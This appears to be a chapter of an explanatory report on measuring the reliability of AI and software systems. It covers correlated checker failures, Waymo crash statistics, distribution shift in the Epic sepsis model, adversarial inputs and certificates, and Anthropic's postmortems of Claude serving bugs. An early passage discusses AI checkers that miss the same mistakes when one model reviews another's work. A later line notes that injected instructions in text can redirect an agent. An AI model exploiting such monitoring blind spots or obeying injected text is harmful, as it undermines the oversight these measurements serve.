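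Checkers can fail together without copying each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one mistake in ten is subtle, and each checker misses 55 percent of the subtle mistakes and 5 percent of the rest. Each still misses 10 percent overall. But even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss

$$0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 \approx 3.3\%$$

of all mistakes, more than three times the figure from simple multiplication.

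In critical systems, engineers sometimes have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, separate versions do improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

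A long test may not reveal that versions tend to fail together. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. A team that then assumed the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

AI checkers miss mistakes often enough that a company can measure how often two of them miss the same ones. It can plant 1,000 known mistakes and count how many get past both checkers. If each checker misses 10% of the mistakes, about 10 would get past both if their misses were independent, and 50 would if the second missed half of what the first missed. This test is worth running whenever one language model reviews another's work, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

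### Accelerated testing

Testers can also shorten a test by getting more information from each hour. Pan and colleagues describe three forms of *accelerated testing*: running more tasks in the same time, using difficult or corrupted inputs, and imposing bad conditions such as storms or broken tools.

Running tasks faster helps most with systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight-control program handling ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing at that speed. A program that handled one input a day could meet the same reliability target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A person or program must also check each output, which may take longer than producing it. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini say the main doubt can now be whether the test software and its judgement of the answers are trustworthy.

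Tests in simulation also rely on the assumption that simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The software crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A rate that high is easy to measure, but showing that a planner was as safe as a human would take about 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash. The simulator also gave Autoware perfect information about its surroundings, so the test could not reveal mistakes in recognising objects.

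Testing on difficult inputs finds failures faster, but it requires a different assumption, about how common those inputs are in ordinary use. Suppose a car drives in fog on 1 percent of its trips and fails on 2 percent of those. Random testing would find about one such failure in 5,000 trips, while 1,000 foggy trips would produce about 20. To convert this into a rate for ordinary use, the team multiplies the 2 percent failure rate in fog by the 1 percent of trips that are foggy. It also has to test any other conditions in which the car often fails.

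Software can pass a hard test and still fail on easier inputs. A bridge that holds twice its usual load will normally hold the usual load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because specific, non-obvious combinations of events cause it to fail.

### Reliability growth

*Reliability growth* is the improvement that comes from finding and fixing faults. Engineers fit a curve to the intervals between failures, which should lengthen with each repair, and use it to estimate how reliable the latest version is. This saves them from restarting the test after every repair, but it assumes that repairs work and that the trend continues.

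Butler and Finelli applied such a curve to a program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet an aviation target. The last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In tests of a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

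A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Pan and colleagues count retraining as a repair for an AI system, but retraining can change a model's answers to inputs unrelated to the original failure. The assumption that each repair is an improvement is therefore weaker for a learned model than for ordinary code, and test results from before the repair may no longer apply.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

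In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

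By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human rate of injury crashes upward because people don't report about 32 percent of these crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

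The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, it found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and includes separate results for intersections.

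| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Difference from human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 271.3 million | 82% lower | 79–85% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 95% lower | 85–99% lower |
| Police-reportable | About 50 million | 68% lower | 60–76% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 56.7 million | 96% lower | 87–99% lower |

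The intersection study published its interval. The other three are calculated from the approximate number of crashes, treating the human rate as exact.

Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo lists its rate of serious crashes as 100 percent below the human rate in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. It drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which puts the upper limit on its rate there at 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta data alone therefore can't rule out that Waymo's true rate there is higher than the human rate.

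A short record can also make a system look bad. Collision Repair Mag reports that the IIHS study found a crash rate in Austin 4 percent above the human rate, but based on only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate across the four cities, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result greatly.

Newer cars have better safety equipment, so comparing Waymo with all human-driven cars might make its driving look safer than it is. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also compared Waymo with the latest generation of human-driven cars. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all drivers and 90 percent lower than for the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little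 of the difference.

A bigger problem is that driverless cars often have nobody aboard to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared fairly severe crashes and found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66 percent of those involving human-driven ones. About half of the driverless cars were empty. Counting only those with passengers raised the 28 percent to 44 percent and removed about 42 percent of the gap. Empty seats may therefore account for some of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes. But crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the advantage.

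These records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the areas they serve. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its percentages imply about three such crashes. If none was fatal, 271.3 million miles is just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement. A single fatal crash would raise the upper limit on the death rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate Kalra and Paddock used.

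### Exposure and clustered failures

All these rates depend on *exposure*, the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. IIHS also identified 70 police-reportable crashes involving other companies' vehicles, but could not calculate rates for them because only Waymo's mileage was available. Jang covers every company that files federal crash reports but has no mileage data, so it can compare only the mix of crash types.

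Incident counts can suggest the wrong trend if they aren't adjusted for how much a system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that monthly self-driving incidents rose slightly while incidents per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues included exposure when they reanalysed the 479 disengagements in California to see whether each company's cars had improved. They modelled the number of disengagements $N_{mt}$ for company $m$ in month $t$ as

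$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{\alpha_m + \beta_m t}\, x_{mt}\big)$$

where $x_{mt}$ is the number of miles driven. The slope $\beta_m$ shows how the rate per mile changes each month, and a negative slope means reliability growth. Waymo's slope was −0.021, a fall of about 2 percent a month. Over two years, that would reduce the rate by about 40 percent.

The uncertainty in this slope depends on how disengagements cluster. A Poisson model assumes that they occur independently at the modelled rate, so the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. A company that expects 9 disengagements in a month would typically see between 6 and 12. But bad weather or a difficult new route can produce many in one month and few in the next. This extra variation is called *overdispersion*, and ignoring it makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

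Waymo's variance was 2.03 times what the Poisson model predicts, so the correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.03, about 1.42, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016. Before the correction, the 95 percent interval for the slope ran from about −0.043 to 0.001, so the improvement was almost statistically significant. The corrected interval runs from −0.052 to 0.010, which is consistent with anything from a 5 percent monthly fall to a 1 percent monthly rise. Pan and colleagues recommend further monitoring of Waymo rather than a claim of progress. Cruise and Pony AI had steeper slopes of −0.072 and −0.146, and their improvement remained clear after the correction.

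Crashes may cluster too. If Waymo's crashes were as overdispersed as its disengagements, the interval for the IIHS result would widen from 60–76 percent to about 57–79 percent, and Waymo's crash rate would still be well below the human rate.

The same calculation would work for AI agents, with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles. It would need field records that link each failure to the amount of use and the system version, and Pan and colleagues say these records do not yet exist.

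## When the conditions of use change

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are strong evidence about the cities where its cars drove them, but weaker evidence about a city with long, snowy winters. Every measured failure rate is likewise weaker evidence about conditions that differ from those in which it was measured. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use.

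### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $X$ be a model's input and $Y$ the right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be split in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by the part that changes. (A *covariate* is an input variable.)

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
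|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, the mix of inputs | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A vision model that learned from daytime pictures has to work at night |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$, how common each answer is | $P(X\mid Y)$ | A disease becomes rarer, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between input and answer | $P(X)$ | A factory closes, and the same loan applications now carry a higher risk of default |

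Real shifts often mix these kinds. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes that critics consider pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for common tasks. The bank with the false zeros faced two kinds at once. When marketing dropped the website rule, zeros for time in the job became more common, which is a covariate shift. Many of these zeros now came from new starters instead of pensioners, so the relation between a zero and default changed too.

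Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on which variables the model is given. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used census records from California to train a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy fell from 81.7 percent in California to 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico, mostly because the same recorded details went with different incomes in the two places. Adding how well each person spoke English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7 percent, which showed that much of the apparent concept shift had come from a missing variable.

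Liu and colleagues also looked at 169 pairs of data sets where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points from one set to the other. Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and answer, was the main cause in at least 80 percent of the pairs. All the data sets were tables of records. Concept shift is probably less common in image recognition, because a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

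### The same test on a rarer disease

Label shift can ruin a test's alarms without affecting its accuracy. Suppose a test has 90 percent *sensitivity*, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90 percent of ill patients, and 90 percent *specificity*, meaning that it raises none for 90 percent of healthy patients. If a share $\pi$ of patients are ill, the share of alarms that are right, or *positive predictive value*, is

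$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Right alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see no change, even as its nurses went from one to eleven false alarms for every real case. If the hospital knows the new share of ill patients, it can at least calculate how likely an alarm now is to be real.

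### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alarms in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

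Distribution shift explains only part of that gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model's inputs also included antibiotic prescriptions. A score that rises after a doctor has acted looks like a good prediction but comes too late to be useful, so the Michigan team left such scores out. Singh said that the two teams defined sepsis differently, and that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

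Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence of shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

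Epic released a second version in 2022. It is trained on each health system's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits in four health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The study cannot separate the effect of local data from that of the better definition.

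Local differences remained large. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20 percent of its alarms were right. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26 percent were right, though the AUC was 0.85. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, at 1.8 percent of visits compared with 6.4 percent at Oregon.

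The study began as soon as each system switched to the new version, so it provides little evidence of how well the model performs over time. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed software that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. Nurses assessed each photograph first and then sent it to an eye specialist. The researchers found that some nurses were better at assessing the photographs than others. Social and environmental factors in the clinics affected the software's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.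 In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede, a researcher at Google Health, recommended evaluating such software in real clinics before deploying it widely.

A clinic's surroundings can cause a covariate shift. For example, poor lighting can make photographs darker than those the software learned from, even though the disease is the same. Rejecting such a photograph is usually safer than risking a wrong answer, but the patient leaves without a result, and an accuracy figure based only on usable photographs would leave out these cases.

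*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a larger trial of the software, which analysed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting damage that threatened a patient's sight, and specialists reviewed every picture as a safeguard. Clinics referred 31.5 percent of these patients, some because their pictures could not be graded. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), notes that this was the first time the programme had used the software to give results during a patient's visit. The trial is good evidence that the software can detect the disease in ordinary clinics, but it did not test the software without specialist review.

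Conditions can also change while a model is used in the same setting. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift in a risk model for American veterans between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic disrupted care. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that the share of the model's alarms that were correct fell over time, so three years of nearly stable performance had not shown that the model would remain reliable for the next two.

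### Models that change their own data

A *feedback loop* occurs when decisions based on a model change the data that people later use to test or retrain it. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. If its model wrongly rejects everyone from one district, the bank collects no repayment records from that district that it could use to correct the mistake.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case with worse consequences. A hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance, so the hospital withholds ECMO and they die. When the team retrains the model on these deaths,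 its estimate falls to zero. ECMO may have improved enough since then to save some such patients, but the hospital cannot learn this from its records because none of them received the treatment.

A loop can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a model raises alarms for 100 patients, of whom 60 would go into shock without treatment, and misses 40 others who go into shock. Its positive predictive value and its sensitivity are both 60 percent. Doctors respond to the alarms and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. The records now contain 20 correct alarms out of 100 and 20 detected cases out of 60, so positive predictive value appears to be 20 percent and sensitivity 33 percent. A hospital might abandon the model because of these figures, even though the lower figures result from treatment the model prompted.

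In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), this effect lowered measured sensitivity by about 40 percent and positive predictive value by about 65 percent when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The model had not changed. A hospital could get an unbiased measurement by hiding the scores of randomly chosen patients from their doctors, but this becomes hard to justify once the alarms are part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding the estimated 40 prevented cases to the 20 recorded ones restores the true 60 percent. To make this estimate, the hospital must know how well the treatment works, and no test can confirm that it has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients.

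Alarms can also bias the records in a model's favour. The 2026 validation counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts these orders can help turn a doubtful case into a recorded one. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the new model arrived.

### Adversarial inputs

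In an *adversarial attack*, someone searches for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. (Data poisoning changes the training data instead.) An attack is a distribution shift in which an opponent picks the worst input available. Ordinary tests measure the average error, where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

$$E\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

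The worst-case error instead counts an input as wrong if any change $\delta$ up to size $\epsilon$ can make it wrong:

$$E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Random noise and a deliberate attack can have very different effects on a classifier, even when they change each pixel by the same amount, because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If random noise moves each value up or down by 0.016, about 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.06. An attacker who moves every value in the direction that raises the total can change it by 24. A person would hardly notice the difference between the noisy picture and the attacked one.

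*Empirical* robustness is the accuracy that remains under known attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares models trained to resist attacks on ImageNet pictures, using attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4 steps. The models classified 26 to 64 percent of attacked pictures correctly and 50 to 84 percent of unaltered ones. An ordinary reference model classified 93.6 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly, so resistance to attack still comes with a considerable loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The figures for attacked pictures are upper limits, because a better attack might cause more errors.

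### What a robustness certificate proves

A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated set, including any attack devised later, can alter the model's answer for a particular input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes *randomized smoothing* as the approach that has worked best so far on large data sets and models. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original picture only slightly alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited number of their classifications.

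If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get the winning answer, the answer cannot change within the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the setup that *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes, $\sigma$ is 0.25, the software estimates a cautious lower limit for $p$ from 10,000 copies, and it gives no answer if that limit is below one half. If the limit is 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

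The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A radius of 0.32, spread evenly over 150,000 values, allows each to change by about a fifth of one brightness step. Certificates for larger changes are harder to get. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods, but measures the radius as the plain sum of the changes. The best result on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 fell from 69.8 percent of pictures certified at a radius of 0.5 to 29.2 percent at a radius of 3. The paper's own method certifies more pictures than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times as fast.

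*LipNeXt* (2026) instead builds models whose output provably cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes, and extends this method to models with billions of parameters. It criticizes smoothing because it needs thousands of runs per picture and can wrongly certify up to about one picture in a thousand. Needing so many runs is a serious drawback for anything that must react quickly. The small chance of a wrong certificate seems less important than what even a perfect certificate doesn't cover.

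A certificate guarantees only that a model's answer for one input will stay the same under the stated changes. The answer can still be wrong, and each new picture needs its own certificate. Fog, a tilted camera or a different hospital's letter marker can alter a picture far more than any radius in these studies allows. This kind of distance is also a poor measure for malicious instructions in text that an agent reads, because one added sentence can completely change what the agent does.

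### Detecting unfamiliar data

*Drift detection* compares recent inputs as a group with a reference set, usually the training data. A simple method is to train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If the second model does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. Checking one variable at a time is easier but can miss changes in how variables combine, which is why *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines covariate shift over all variables together. For example, a bank's data could contain as many pensioners and as many zeros as before, even though the zeros now belong to students instead of pensioners.

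*Out-of-distribution detection* checks whether a single input is unlike the data the model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to explain why a warning may be needed. A Chinese sign is outside the operating envelope of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the envelope, but the training data may have included too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in its training data, and a detector that flags only unfamiliar pictures would miss this.

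One common detector flags inputs for which the model's highest predicted probability is low. This takes very little computation, but studies reviewed by Gopinath and colleagues show that neural networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a numerical target, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector must catch at a given rate of false alarms. The team also has to decide what the system does after a warning, for example when a car detects an unknown sign at 60 mph.

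*Conformal prediction* attaches a guarantee to a set of possible answers. The team takes $n$ labelled cases that it did not use for training and gives each a score $s_i$, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. To be right 90 percent of the time with 99 such cases, it sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold $q$. For a new input $x$, the software returns every answer whose score is no higher:

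$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le q\,\}$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.7, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. For a patient with probabilities of 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.35 for bronchitis and 0.15 for asthma, the software returns pneumonia and bronchitis. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists.

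The 90 percent is an average over all patients, so the sets could be right much less often for a small group. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, because the new case is not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the team can restore an approximate guarantee by giving more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new ones, but concept shift requires new labels.

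### Why watching inputs is not enough

Suppose a bank receives the same mix of applications every month. A large employer then closes, and the risk of default doubles for every kind of applicant. The distribution of applications, $P(X)$, has not changed, and neither has the distribution of the model's estimates, which depend only on the applications. Any monitor that uses only inputs and estimates will therefore raise an alarm as often as before. A more sensitive monitor would not help, because the change does not affect the data it receives. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems that set similar limits on predicting a model's decline without labels.

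Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. If a clinic starts to see more young patients and the model is especially accurate for them, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the model's performance has improved. With enough data, a statistical test will also detect differences too small to matter.

Confirming whether the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed requires the correct answers, which may arrive late. A bank that predicts default within a year has to wait a year for the full result. If it makes 1,000 loans a month and the default rate rises from 3 to 6 percent, it will have made 12,000 loans by then and can expect about 360 more defaults than it planned for. It can use missed payments in the second month as a proxy, but their relation to eventual default may change too.

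Image models are easier to check, because an expert can label a picture the same day. The Thai trial sent every picture to a specialist, but a clinic can send a random sample. If the error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, a sample of 200 pictures will contain about 20 errors. At the old rate, fewer than 1 percent of such samples would contain 20 or more.

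## Changes to the software and settings around a model

A system's failure rate can also change while its users and their requests stay the same. A company that runs a language model may leave the model's parameters, or *weights*, unchanged for months. In that time it may create new configurations by rewriting the instructions the model receives before every conversation, lowering the default amount of reasoning, adding a tool, or moving requests to different servers.

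If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for everything else in the configuration, the chance that the system fails on a request $x$ is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid x, \theta, c)$$

A test before release estimates the failure rate for one setup $c$. Anyone who applies the result to another setup needs a separate reason to think that the difference doesn't matter. Even a small change can matter, since one line of instructions can affect every answer. On ShellBench, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-6 Astra's pass rate by about ten percentage points.

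### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to faults in the software that served the models.

On 5 August, this software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up to handle up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

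The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. Suppose 1,000 users send 20 messages each and 16 percent of messages go to the wrong server. If the software routed each message independently, nearly everyone would get a few poor answers. If it always kept each user on the same server, 160 users would get 20 poor answers each and the other 840 would get none. This helps explain why some users complained bitterly while others saw nothing wrong.

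The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

### A bug that a workaround had hidden

The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. To produce each token, a language model gives every candidate a probability, and software picks one at random from the more likely ones. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

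In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the candidates at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the most probable token could differ between steps. For example, 0.4012 and 0.4008 differ in 32 bits but round to the same value in the 16-bit format.

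On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic released code that fixed this mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

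This bug was a dormant fault for about eight months. Removing the workaround exposed it, and a request in a batch of the wrong size could then activate it. The resulting error was a list of candidates that was missing the best one. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives Paris 97 percent, Lyon 2 percent and Nice 1 percent. If Paris is missing from the list, the software will pick Lyon two times out of three. A failure occurs if the user receives that answer, though Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Tests run with the workaround in place could be accurate for that configuration without showing how the system would behave without the workaround.

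The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after reading users' complaints, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4.

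### Why Anthropic's checks missed these faults

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and had released changes to small groups of users first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture the problems users were reporting. Suppose Sonnet 4 gets 80 percent of 500 test questions right on the proper servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones. Sending 0.8 percent of questions to the wrong servers would lower the average score by 0.16 points, and sending 16 percent, as in the worst hour, would lower it by 3.2 points. Chance typically moves a score on such a test by nearly 2 points, so a single test during that hour might not have raised suspicion.

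Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), the company's running notice to customers, described two faults. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about another model at that point. The full account came out on 17 September.

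### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026, this time because Anthropic changed the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. None of them affected developers who used the models directly through the *API*, the interface through which other programs send requests.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The company had misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality that its tests had found. Telling users they could raise the setting themselves had not helped much,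 because most kept the default.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code stores the model's earlier reasoning. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug caused the deletion to repeat on every turn for the rest of the session. An agent could then still see its edits but not its reasons for them. For example, it might remove an old function that it had earlier decided to keep because the payroll program uses it. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

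The faulty code had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused trouble only in sessions left idle, which a short test would not include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty changes. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

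On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be due to chance, but seeing it in both models makes a real effect more likely.

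Outside measurements were mixed. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47 percent fall in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52 percent of Opus 4.7's coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. If Veracode tested the models through the API, it could not have detected changes to Claude Code.

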